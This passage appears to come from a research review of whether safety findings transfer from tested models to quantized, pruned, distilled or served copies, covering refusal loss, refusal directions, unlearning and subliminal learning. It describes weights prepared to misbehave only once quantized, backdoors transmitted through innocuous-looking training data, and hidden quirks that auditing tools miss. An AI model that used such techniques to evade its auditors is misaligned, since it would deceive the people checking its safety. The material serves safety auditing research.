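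Later tests try to make an audit harder to detect. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) sends each prompt to the endpoint only once and ranks the reply among several from the reference copy. If the endpoint and the reference copy have the same distribution of replies, every rank is equally likely, so an uneven spread of ranks is evidence that the distributions differ.

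*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies model equality testing to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. In the test, one service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official ones on maths and science questions. The study also used two sets of harmful requests. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify that a service is faithful, because the result covers only the sampled prompts.

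The reference can also be uncertain, because outsiders can't run a closed model's weights themselves and must compare one served copy with another. *KBF* (2026), which covers 16 commercial endpoints, takes its reference replies from a fixed provider through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different companies. A match shows that two served copies behave alike on the test, but both might differ from the version the developer tested for safety.

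A test that finds a difference rarely reveals the cause. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a provider might have substituted a smaller model, rounded the weights or mixed replies from two models. Outside auditors usually have to rely on the provider for an explanation. In its 2025 postmortem, quoted by Willison, Anthropic said it doesn't typically share so much technical detail about its infrastructure.

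The cause may even lie outside both the weights and the forward pass. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a new series of complaints to three changes in its coding product: a lower default amount of reasoning, a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, and a new instruction to keep replies short. In the notation y = f(θ, x), the last two changed x, the text the model received. Anthropic could confirm by checking its own servers that the underlying service was unaffected, but its users could not.

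## Safety under quantized and pruned weights

People who run a chat model on a laptop or phone rarely use the weights its developer tested. They usually download a quantized copy, with each weight rounded to about 4 bits, that takes up about a quarter of the space. Other people prune models by setting some of the weights to zero. Both methods change θ itself, so they are related to, but not examples of, the cases in which θ stays fixed and only the forward pass changes. But several studies check both refusals and the mechanism behind them in the same compressed models, so they can show whether the two kinds of finding transfer together.

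### What rounding does to the weights

The simplest quantization method splits each weight matrix into small groups and rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 evenly spaced levels for its group. If the weights in a group of 64 range from −0.75 to 0.75, the levels are 0.1 apart, so a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.25 and no weight changes by more than 0.05. The file stores a 4-bit code for each weight and a scale and offset for each group, or about 4.5 bits per weight in total.

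The names GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ recur in the research. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. GGUF copies come in a range of sizes, from Q8_0, at about 8.5 bits per weight, down to Q2_K. AWQ and GPTQ are methods that usually produce 4-bit weights and use sample text to choose the rounded values.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) shows that the changed weight values alone account for the changed behaviour. Kaya subtracted the original weights from the rounded ones to get the rounding error E, added E to the original weights, and ran the result as an ordinary 16-bit model. This model chose the same first token as the real 4-bit copy on at least 99.5% of prompts and showed the same changes in safety to within 1.4 percentage points. Quantization therefore changes the weights but keeps the function,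 taking f(θ, x) to f(θ + E, x), while deleting Swish changes the function itself, taking f(θ, x) to g(θ, x). As with cache rounding, we can't use these results to predict how many refusals would flip without Swish.

### When quality holds and refusal falls

Operators often check whether a compressed model still writes well and assume that its safety has held up too. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this assumption on 51 combinations of model and format, six of which served as baselines. The combinations covered six models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters, a range of GGUF sizes, and 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies. Each combination received 735 prompts that measured quality and 468 that measured safety, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, and tests of truthfulness and bias.

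Kadadekar then calculated, for each model, how strongly each quality measure correlated with each safety measure across formats. All 36 pairs of measures correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. For example, BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a reply with that of a reference answer, rose and fell with refusal in three models and moved in the opposite direction in the other three.

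Each correlation rests on only a handful of formats, so the mixed signs are weaker evidence than they may seem. If quality and safety were unrelated, each model's correlation would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and the six would have mixed signs 31 times in 32. The results therefore show that quality is not a dependable shortcut for judging safety, but they don't show that better quality comes at the expense of safety in some models.

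The individual failures are more convincing. Kadadekar classed a copy as a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine copies met this definition.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
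| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

A tenth copy, Mistral 7B at Q2_K, narrowly missed the quality threshold. The AWQ and GPTQ copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B lost both quality and safety, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them.

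In the milder GGUF formats (Q8_0, Q6_K, Q5_K_M and Q4_K_M), no model's refusal rate moved by more than 2.7 points, as scored by an AI judge. However, Kadadekar's full set of safety checks still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M copies.

The same judge's labels give smaller losses than those in the table, probably because the table's figures come from a program that searches for typical refusal phrases. The judge's largest change for any GPTQ copy was 51 points, compared with 68 in the table. Its largest change at Q3_K_S was 8.2 points, below the 10-point threshold, so the hidden-danger classification there depends on the scorer. Kadadekar also had a second AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies. Its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of them, and none of the ten classifications changed.

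### The refusal direction can survive when refusal does not

Kadadekar also examined the refusal direction, which researchers usually find by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. In all 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies, including the Llama 3.2 1B copy whose refusal rate fell by 68 points, the direction's cosine similarity to the original model's stayed above 0.97. That corresponds to an angle of at most 14 degrees, in a space where two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular.

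The internal finding therefore transferred, but the behavioural conclusion did not. Kadadekar found no detectable difference in cosine between the dangerous copies and the others. The sample is small and contains no GGUF copies, so a weak relationship could exist. Even so, a high cosine doesn't guarantee that a copy still refuses harmful requests.

Quantization can weaken refusal without changing the refusal direction. Suppose that harmful requests average 8 along this direction, harmless ones average 2, and the model refuses when the value is above 6. If quantization lowers every value by 3, the averages become 5 and −1. The difference between them is still 6, so the calculated direction is the same and its cosine with the original is 1, but the model no longer refuses the average harmful request. The cosine also does not depend on length, so it would stay at 1 even if the gap between the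 two averages shrank to almost nothing.

An intervention finding can also hold after compression. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, recalculated the refusal direction in quantized and pruned copies of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Removing the direction from the activations made the copies comply with many more harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The claim that a single direction controls refusal therefore held in every copy under the kind of fresh test that Joshi and colleagues ask for. However, a direction can control refusal even in a model that refuses too rarely.

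Kaya tried a more informative measure, how far each prompt's activations lay along the original model's refusal direction just before the reply, but it still predicted behaviour poorly. In Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit rounding lowered this value by 0.80 on a test where the model also became more willing to help with harmful requests. Random changes to the weights lowered it by 0.66 without making the model more compliant. On another set of prompts, the same 4-bit copy's value fell by 1.42 with no significant change in its behaviour. In Llama-3.2-3B, the measure correlated only moderately with compliance across 14 altered copies (−0.54).

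The mismatch also occurs in reverse. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) translated each model's activations into the words they made more likely and counted those related to danger or refusal. It then measured how often a random harmful prompt produced more such words than a random harmless prompt with alarming wording, where 50% is chance. In Qwen3-1.7B, 4-bit rounding lowered this figure from 89.5% to 85.4%, but the share of harmful replies also fell slightly, from 20.4% to 18.8%. Someone relying on the internal measure would have expected the model to become less safe.

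This matters for surrogates because researchers often check them by looking for the same internal features as in the deployed model. An auditor who finds nearly the same refusal direction in both models has learned something about how they represent harmful requests. The auditor would still need to compare the models' actual refusals.

### Screening copies by the wording of their refusals

Since internal measures did not identify the dangerous copies, Kadadekar based a screen on the text of refusals. Aligned models often open their refusals with the same few phrases, but the dangerous copies tended to use more varied openings and write longer refusals. The screen, called the Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI), compares four features of a copy's refusals with the original's: the share that use the most common opening, the number of different openings relative to the number of refusals,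 how evenly the refusals are spread across openings, and average length.

RTSI is a weighted sum of these four changes, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Changes that correlated more strongly with lost refusals in the study get more weight. The GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.43. The share of its refusals that used the most common opening had fallen by 33.5 percentage points, and its average refusal had grown by 68 tokens.

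With a cutoff of 0.10, RTSI classed 23 of the 45 compressed copies as low-risk and flagged the other 22 for further testing, including all ten hidden or near-hidden dangers and 12 other copies. Any screen of this kind is likely to raise some false alarms, because a model can change its wording and still refuse, as Qwen2.5-3B did when Chen and colleagues discarded part of its cache.

But Kadadekar chose the screen's features, weights and cutoff using the same 45 copies. As a partial check, Kadadekar scored each copy with weights recalculated from the other 44, and the screen still caught all ten. However, those 44 usually included copies of the same model in other formats, and the features and cutoff stayed the same. Ten successes out of ten are also compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%. Kadadekar recommends recalibrating the screen for any new set of models or methods and does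 not treat a low score as proof of safety.

A simpler screen that used only the change in the number of different openings did nearly as well, catching nine of the ten. Either screen requires an operator to send harmful prompts to both models and collect their refusals, which is most of the work of a direct safety test.

### Errors of the same size can have opposite effects

A 4-bit copy could become less safe because of how much its weights changed or because of the pattern of those changes. Kaya separated these explanations using two tests on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. In the "forced start" test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to a harmful request and measured how often the model went on to produce harmful content. The other test used 400 jailbreak prompts and let the model begin its own reply.

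Two of the models changed, in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content in 24.2% of forced starts at 4 bits, up from 18.0%. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. It also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so its lower compliance was not simply due to better recognition of harm.

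Kaya then altered the original weights in other ways. The table gives the percentage-point change in harmful or compliant replies. The alterations in the first three rows are the same size.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit rounding error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| The same error with every sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled or random errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
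| AWQ at 4 bits | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| 8-bit rounding | +0.7 | −1.3 |

Random changes had little effect on average, and reversing the real error reversed the estimated effect, although neither reversed result was statistically significant on its own. When Kaya halved or doubled the error, the effect shrank or grew roughly in proportion. This is what we would expect if the change in a refusal score is approximately

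change in score ≈ g₁E₁ + g₂E₂ + …,

where E₁ is the error in the first weight and g₁ is that weight's effect on the score. Suppose two weights have effects of 1 and −1. Errors of 0.1 and −0.1 then change the score by 0.2. Reversing both changes it by −0.2, and errors of 0.1 and 0.1 cancel out. All three pairs of errors are the same size.

Llama's random results varied more than their average suggests. The three copies with shuffled errors complied 4.8 points less often on average, about half the real effect, while the three with Gaussian errors complied 2.5 points more often. Six random copies give only a rough idea of how much results vary, but the size of the error clearly did not determine its effect.

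General language ability was no better as a guide to changes in safety. Applying half of Llama's rounding error raised perplexity on the original model's harmless replies by only about 0.5%, but lowered compliance with jailbreaks by 5.8 points. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch in Llama 3 8B. Rounding its weights to 4 bits raised perplexity from 8.3 to 9.0 and the success rate of harmful requests from 10.7% to 21.0%. Random noise in the weights raised perplexity more, to 10.4, but raised the success rate only to 14.7%.

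### Weighing the conflicting results

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of compression methods. According to the summary in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026), it found that quantization was generally safer than pruning and that 4-bit copies of Llama 2 kept or improved their fairness scores. Later results are harder to reconcile. Prosvirnin and colleagues tested six models at 8 or 4 bits and found that the share of harmful replies changed by at most 2.9 percentage points, and that 4-bit quantization did not raise it in any model. Kadadekar found large losses in safety, as did Liu and colleagues.

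Results can differ partly because some studies count flips, meaning individual answers or labels that change, while others compare overall rates. Dutta and colleagues showed in 2024 that many answers can change while accuracy stays level, and Kaya found the same with safety labels. Even 8-bit rounding changed the label on 3% to 10% of forced-start prompts, with no significant change in the overall rate. A flip count at 4 bits therefore has to be compared with a baseline, such as the count at 8 bits, before anyone can attribute a loss of safety to 4-bit rounding.

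*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sent 100 harmful prompts to six models and reported how many decisions flipped and how many refusals were lost. Subtracting the lost refusals from the flipped decisions gives the number of new refusals.

| Model | Lost at 4 bits | New at 4 bits | Lost with 20% pruned | New with 20% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
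| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Mistral 7B | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

At 4 bits, the six models Li and colleagues tested lost 34 refusals and gained 46, and only Gemma refused less often overall. These results don't fit their conclusion that compression systematically weakens safety. As in Kaya's results, many individual decisions changed, with little consistent direction. The lost refusals are still failures for anyone who relied on the original model's answers to those requests.

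#### Format

Studies that appear to test the same format may be testing different weights. Kadadekar found that Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate fell by 22.7 points in the AWQ copy and 20.9 points in the GPTQ copy. In Kaya's tests of the same model, the AWQ copy showed no significant change, and the GPTQ copy's rate of compliance with jailbreaks fell by 5.2 points. The two researchers used different prompts, but they also made their copies with different software, which introduced different rounding errors. The label "Llama 3.2 3B in GPTQ" therefore doesn't identify exactly which model was tested.

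Findings are more consistent for the milder formats. Both researchers found little overall change with Q4_K_M, and neither found a clear loss at 8 bits. Prosvirnin et al. and Li et al. used NF4, another 4-bit format, and their results show no general fall in refusals. These results don't guarantee that a particular copy is safe, since 11.5% to 15.8% of individual labels still changed in Kaya's Q4_K_M copies.

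#### Model size

Smaller models seem more fragile. In Kadadekar's results, AWQ and GPTQ lowered refusal by more than 60 points in Llama 3.2 1B, just over 20 in the 3B version, and between 12 and 16 in Mistral 7B. Within the Llama family, Li and colleagues counted 21 flips at 4 bits for the 1B model and six for the 8B model.

But size does not explain everything. Mistral 7B had 18 flips, while the smaller Gemma 2 2B had only five. The model whose attack success rate nearly doubled in Liu and colleagues' experiment has 8 billion parameters. These recent experiments tested models with up to 9 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the far larger models that commercial services run.

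#### Judges and prompts

How researchers judge replies can matter as much as the format. One model that Prosvirnin and colleagues tested, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, responded to every harmful request by saying that the request was illegal and then offering an alternative. Their keyword filter counted none of these replies as refusals. Li and colleagues' filter counts any reply containing "illegal" as a refusal, so it would have put the same model's refusal rate at 100%.

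More careful judging can also change the size of an effect without changing its direction. In Kaya's forced-start test, an AI judge put Qwen2.5-3B's increase in harmful replies at 6.2 points. Based on Kaya's own labels, the increase was 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33. Many replies reached the 128-token limit just as the model began to comply, and the AI judge tended not to count these as harmful.

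Studies also disagree partly because they use different prompts. Qwen2.5-3B became less safe when Kaya supplied the start of a compliant reply, but not when the model generated its own opening. Al Hakim and colleagues tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in English, Korean and Arabic, and found that quantization weakened safety most outside English. An operator who tests a quantized copy only in English could miss most of the damage.

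### Pruning

Pruning methods differ in how they choose which weights to remove. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest ones. Another common method, Wanda, multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of the input it receives, then removes the weights with the lowest products. If a weight of 0.1 receives inputs of size 50 and a weight of 0.5 receives inputs of size 2, magnitude pruning would remove the first, but Wanda would remove the second, because 0.5 × 2 is less than 0.1 × 50.

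After 10% of the weights were pruned by magnitude, none of Li and colleagues' six models refused fewer harmful prompts overall, although some individual decisions changed. After 20% were pruned, three of the six refused less often. The largest net drops were five refusals per 100 prompts for Qwen2.5 7B and four for Llama 3.2 1B, which are small differences for such a small test.

Chhabra and Khalili removed half of the weights. For the pruning method Wanda, they measured the inputs on either ordinary instructions or harmful requests that the model had refused. The table shows the success rate of attacks that add an adversarial string to a harmful request.

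| Version | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9% | 1% |
| Wanda, using refused harmful requests | 13% | 4% |
| Wanda, using ordinary instructions | 24% | 13% |
| Magnitude pruning | 35% | (too damaged to test) |

The two Wanda copies of each model have the same number of weights and come from the same θ, but attacks succeeded about two to three times as often against the copy pruned with ordinary instructions. A safety finding about a pruned model therefore depends partly on the text used to prune it.

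Pruning also disturbed the refusal direction more than quantization did. Researchers take the direction from the layer and token position where it affects refusal most strongly. That location stayed the same in all four quantized copies but changed in four of the five pruned ones. Chhabra and Khalili link this change to the loss of safety, but the two did not always occur together. The location changed in the Llama 2 copy pruned with refused requests, which remained almost as safe as the original on plain requests. It stayed the same in the Llama 3 copy pruned with ordinary instructions, which became much easier to attack.

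Refusal may be vulnerable because relatively few weights support it. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) cites several studies in which removing 1% to 5% of neurons, chosen for their role in safety, seriously weakened refusal with little effect on general ability. It proposes repeatedly removing such neurons and retraining the model, so that refusal depends on more of the network. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) instead presents a pruning method that protects the parts that matter for refusal when it detects an adversarial prompt. At a pruning ratio of 30%, refusal rates were up to 50% higher than with a standard method that used the same amount of computation.

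### Rounding can undo a small edit

"Unlearning" trains a model to stop giving certain information, such as copyrighted text or dangerous instructions, while keeping its other abilities. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) found that rounding the weights to 4 bits could restore much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge.

Rounding can have this effect if unlearning changes the weights only slightly. In the earlier group with levels 0.1 apart, suppose that unlearning moves a weight from 0.23 to 0.26. Both values round to 0.25, so the change is lost in the 4-bit copy. If this happens to most of the weights that unlearning changed, the quantized model will be almost identical to a quantized copy of the model before unlearning. A test at 16 bits could then correctly show that the knowledge is gone, but that finding would not transfer to the 4-bit copy.

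Rounding may also partly undo the removal of a safety mechanism. Prosvirnin and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-4B with its refusal direction removed. At 4 bits, the internal measure of danger recognition rose from 59% to 68%, perhaps because rounding had erased part of the edit. But the share of harmful replies fell only from 90.4% to 87.5%, a difference of about nine of 313 replies, and the keyword filter still found no refusals.

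Kaya cites research showing that attackers can also prepare weights that behave harmlessly at full precision but misbehave once quantized. Passing a safety test on the original weights therefore does not show that quantized copies are safe.

### Repairing quantized models

The most direct repair is to leave some weights unrounded. Al Hakim and colleagues estimate how much each weight matters to a task from the squared gradient, which measures how sensitive the model's error is to that weight. They then calculate

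safety score = importance for safety − β × importance for general text,

where β sets the balance between the two. They add a similar score for fairness and keep the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits. If β is 1, a weight with a safety importance of 5 and a general importance of 1 scores 4, while one with importances of 5 and 10 scores −5 and is likely to be rounded. The method therefore protects weights that matter specifically for safety or fairness, and relies on ordinary quantization to preserve the rest. Al Hakim and colleagues report that it reduced the damage without any retraining.

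Another option is to make the model more robust before rounding it. Liu and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B 100 steps of ordinary safety training, then switched to zeroth-order optimization, which tries small random changes to the weights and uses the results to choose each update. This favours weights that remain safe when disturbed. Other researchers have applied the same idea to unlearning.

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary training, which cut the success rate of harmful requests against the 4-bit copy from 21.0% to 9.0% and narrowed the gap between the 4-bit and 16-bit versions from 10.3 points to 2.3. The second stage left the 4-bit rate at 9.0% when Liu and colleagues applied it to selected layers, and lowered it to 6.7% when they applied it to the whole model. The second stage helped more clearly when they also rounded the activations to 4 bits.

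Fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals, especially if the training data contains harmful examples, but quantization can be used to restore them. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this while converting the model to 8 bits. The method first finds a boundary in each layer of the original model, before fine-tuning, that separates activations on harmful and harmless requests. It then adjusts the scaling and clipping of the fine-tuned model's numbers during quantization. The adjustments are meant to keep activations on harmless requests close to their previous values and move activations on harmful ones further onto the harmful side of the boundary.

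In a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on data in which 10% of the examples were harmful, the repair reduced the share of harmful replies from 44.2% to 8.7%. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell only from 48.3% to 47.8%. The repair took about 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The main comparisons do not show whether the repaired model also refuses more harmless requests.

In this case the quantized copy is much safer than the 16-bit model it came from. An auditor who tested only the copy would seriously underestimate how often the 16-bit model gives harmful replies.

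## Evidence from distilled and separately trained models

A quantized or pruned copy keeps the original model's weights in altered form, but a distilled student, which learns by imitating a teacher model, need not share any of its teacher's weights. Models from different companies usually have even less in common. Comparing such models provides evidence about the removal of Swish only by analogy, but it can show which findings carry over when two models share only their behaviour or only their origin.

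### One quirk, seven training methods

Researchers often test interpretability tools on "model organisms", models deliberately trained to behave oddly or harmfully. Because the researchers already know the behaviour, they can check whether a tool reveals it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a tool's success depends on how the model learned the behaviour.

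The researchers gave models with about 1 billion parameters one of three harmless quirks: belief in false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the military came up. They trained seven versions for each quirk. They made six by adding the quirk to a finished model with DPO, example conversations or synthetic documents, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated text. For the seventh, they added the quirk to the preference data originally used to train OLMo 2, an open model, and reran that stage of training. This was meant to resemble how an unwanted behaviour might arise during normal development.

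Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training so that all versions showed a given quirk about equally often. On new prompts, nearly all showed it at a rate within six percentage points of the seventh version's. Differences in how often the quirk appears are therefore unlikely to explain large differences in a tool's success.

One of the tools, the logit lens, translates activations into the words they make more likely. The researchers applied it to the difference between each submarine model's activations and those of the model it came from. In the last layer of the OLMo models, submarine-related words received from 3.4% to 68.7% of the probability, depending on the training method. When the researchers applied the lens to the finished model alone, as an auditor without the earlier model would have to, these words received at most about 0.001%.

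Another tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about a second model's activations. The researchers collected activations on prompts unrelated to the quirk, and an AI investigator tried to identify the quirk from the oracle's answers.

They then distilled the quirky models by fine-tuning clean models on their replies, and again matched how often the quirk appeared. The quirk was much harder to find in the distilled models.

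| Models | Correct identifications with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Trained directly | 41.1% |
| Distilled, all teachers | 16.3% |
| Distilled from teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from teachers trained with DPO | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained models are easier to read partly because their training text is stylistically unnatural and leaves traces in the activations. A student model learns the quirk from its teacher's ordinary replies, which may not leave such traces.

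An auditor who applies an activation oracle only to a distilled copy could therefore miss a quirk that the same tool would reveal in the teacher. Similarly, a tool that works on a model organism may fail on a deployed model with the same behaviour.

The students always started from a different base model than their teachers, so the experiment does not show whether sharing a base model would have preserved more of the internal evidence. The quirks were also harmless, and the models were small.

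### Two distillations of the same base model

A common origin doesn't guarantee similar safety either. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on 121 models for the evaluation platform *aiXamine*. They compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B with two distilled versions of each. One was distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and the other came from the Cogito series, which uses a method called IDA.

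IDA improved Qwen's adversarial robustness, while R1 distillation reduced it to 7.9 out of 100. The test measures whether a model still classifies sentences correctly, for example as positive or negative, after someone subtly changes their wording, and it does not involve harmful requests. With Llama, IDA lowered robustness moderately, and R1 distillation nearly eliminated it.

| Test (higher is better) | Llama 3.1 8B | Version distilled from R1 |
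|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 56.9 | 2.6 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar writing styles | 79.4 | 10.0 |
| Safety alignment | 96.6 | 73.4 |
| Jailbreak robustness | 55.4 | 43.9 |
| Answering harmless prompts | 90.3 | 89.2 |

Deniz and colleagues attribute the problem to how the R1 students were trained. The students imitated text written by the teacher but never received corrections on their own text. In the researchers' account, this made the students overconfident in their predictions, so a small change in the input could flip the answer. The researchers also compared final-layer activations on 50 altered sentences. The R1 version of Llama had an average cosine similarity of 0.09 to the original, while the IDA version had 0.83.

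The activations show that R1 distillation changed the model more, but not that overconfidence caused the low scores. Another model distilled from R1, based on Qwen3 8B, scored 65.6 on the same robustness test. A model that guessed at random between "positive" and "negative" would score about 50, so 2.6 and 10.0 are suspiciously low. Reasoning models often write at length before they answer, and the tests cut replies off at 2,048 tokens, so many replies may have lacked an answer in the expected form. The drop in safety alignment is probably less affected by this problem, since a refusal doesn't need a fixed format.

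### Subliminal learning

Distillation can also transfer traits unintentionally. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that a student can acquire its teacher's preferences from data with no apparent connection to them, an effect they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*.

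The researchers told a teacher model in its system prompt that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed any reply that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest, and asked this student to name its favourite animal. They trained a control student on numbers the model had written without the system prompt.

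Qwen2.5-7B students often acquired the teacher's preference, and the effect was stronger for politicians than for animals. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, a student named Trump in about 78% of replies, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. Even in Qwen, students of teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did.

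Inspecting the data would have given little warning. When the teacher preferred pandas, a simple classifier could barely distinguish its number sequences from ordinary ones.

#### Why the same weights help

Cloud and colleagues offered a theoretical explanation, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarize in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's change.

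The argument is easiest to see for a small change. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, and let δ be the change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If the student takes one step of size η towards the teacher's output, measured by squared error, its weights change by

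Δ = ηJᵀJδ.

The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is then

δ · Δ = η|Jδ|²,

which is never negative. This holds for any input, including a list of numbers.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the trait grows with the first. The teacher's weights changed by (0.3, 0.1). On a number sequence, the output rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and 2 for each unit of the second, so the teacher's change raised its output by 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. With η = 0.1, the student's weights change by 0.1 × 0.5 × (1, 2) = (0.05, 0.1), and the trait grows because the first weight has risen.

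A student with different starting weights might have an output that falls by 1 for each unit increase in the first weight. Training it to imitate the same rise of 0.5 changes its weights by (−0.05, 0.1), which weakens the trait. Even when the student and teacher share starting weights, the argument guarantees only that the student's change overlaps with the teacher's whole change, so a particular trait may still fail to transfer.

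#### How much the starting point matters

Tang and colleagues tested this by varying what the teacher and student had in common. They used Pythia-160M, a small language model with several versions that differ in their initial random weights, the order of their training data, or both. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and by how much those students exceeded their own controls.

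| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer was much stronger between copies of the same trained model, but it also occurred between models with different initial weights, including between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. These results contradict *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that transfer requires shared initial weights. Sharing only the initial weights also gave no consistent advantage. Among OLMo models, the median increase was 2.1 points for pairs that shared initial weights but not training text, and 3.4 points for pairs that shared training text but not initial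 weights.

The form of the training signal also matters. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues gave students the teacher's full list of token probabilities instead of sampled numbers. The preference then transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in the smaller models they compared directly, copies of the same model had no consistent advantage. But the full list includes the probabilities of animal names, and when the researchers removed those names from a version of this training, almost none of the preference transferred from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M.

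The effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the weights. The effect vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights, although Tang and colleagues later produced it that way in Pythia. Nief and colleagues also found that the student's system prompt can switch the trait on or off. One student that had learned a preference for wolves mentioned them in 97.9% of replies under the system prompt from its fine-tuning, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. An auditor who tested this student only with the default prompt would have missed the preference.

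*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the teacher's system prompt has much the same effect as adding one vector to its activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Removing that vector's influence from the training data prevented the trait from transferring.

#### What this means for a changed forward pass

Subliminal learning suggests that models with the same weights respond to the same training in related ways, but it does not show that two forward passes through those weights produce similar outputs. The teachers and students that shared weights also shared a forward pass, and the argument depends on both, because J contains the derivatives of f(θ, x). Deleting Swish changes those derivatives even if θ stays the same. The overlap could then be negative, as it can be for a student with different starting weights.

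The experiments show that harmless-looking training data isn't enough to establish that a distilled surrogate is safe. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that earlier work found backdoors can also pass to student models through such data.

### The same answer for different reasons

Outsiders who want to explain a closed model often have to study an open one instead. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works by comparing eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

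Their main test used 3,270 true-or-false questions about short passages. For each question, they calculated a model's log-odds, the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false". They then deleted one sentence at a time and took the change in log-odds as that sentence's attribution.

Two models can have the same log-odds but very different attributions. Suppose both answer "true" with log-odds of 3. Deleting the first sentence lowers model A's log-odds to 0.5 and model B's to 2.8, while deleting the second lowers A's to 2.8 and B's to 0.5. A therefore relies mostly on the first sentence, and B on the second.

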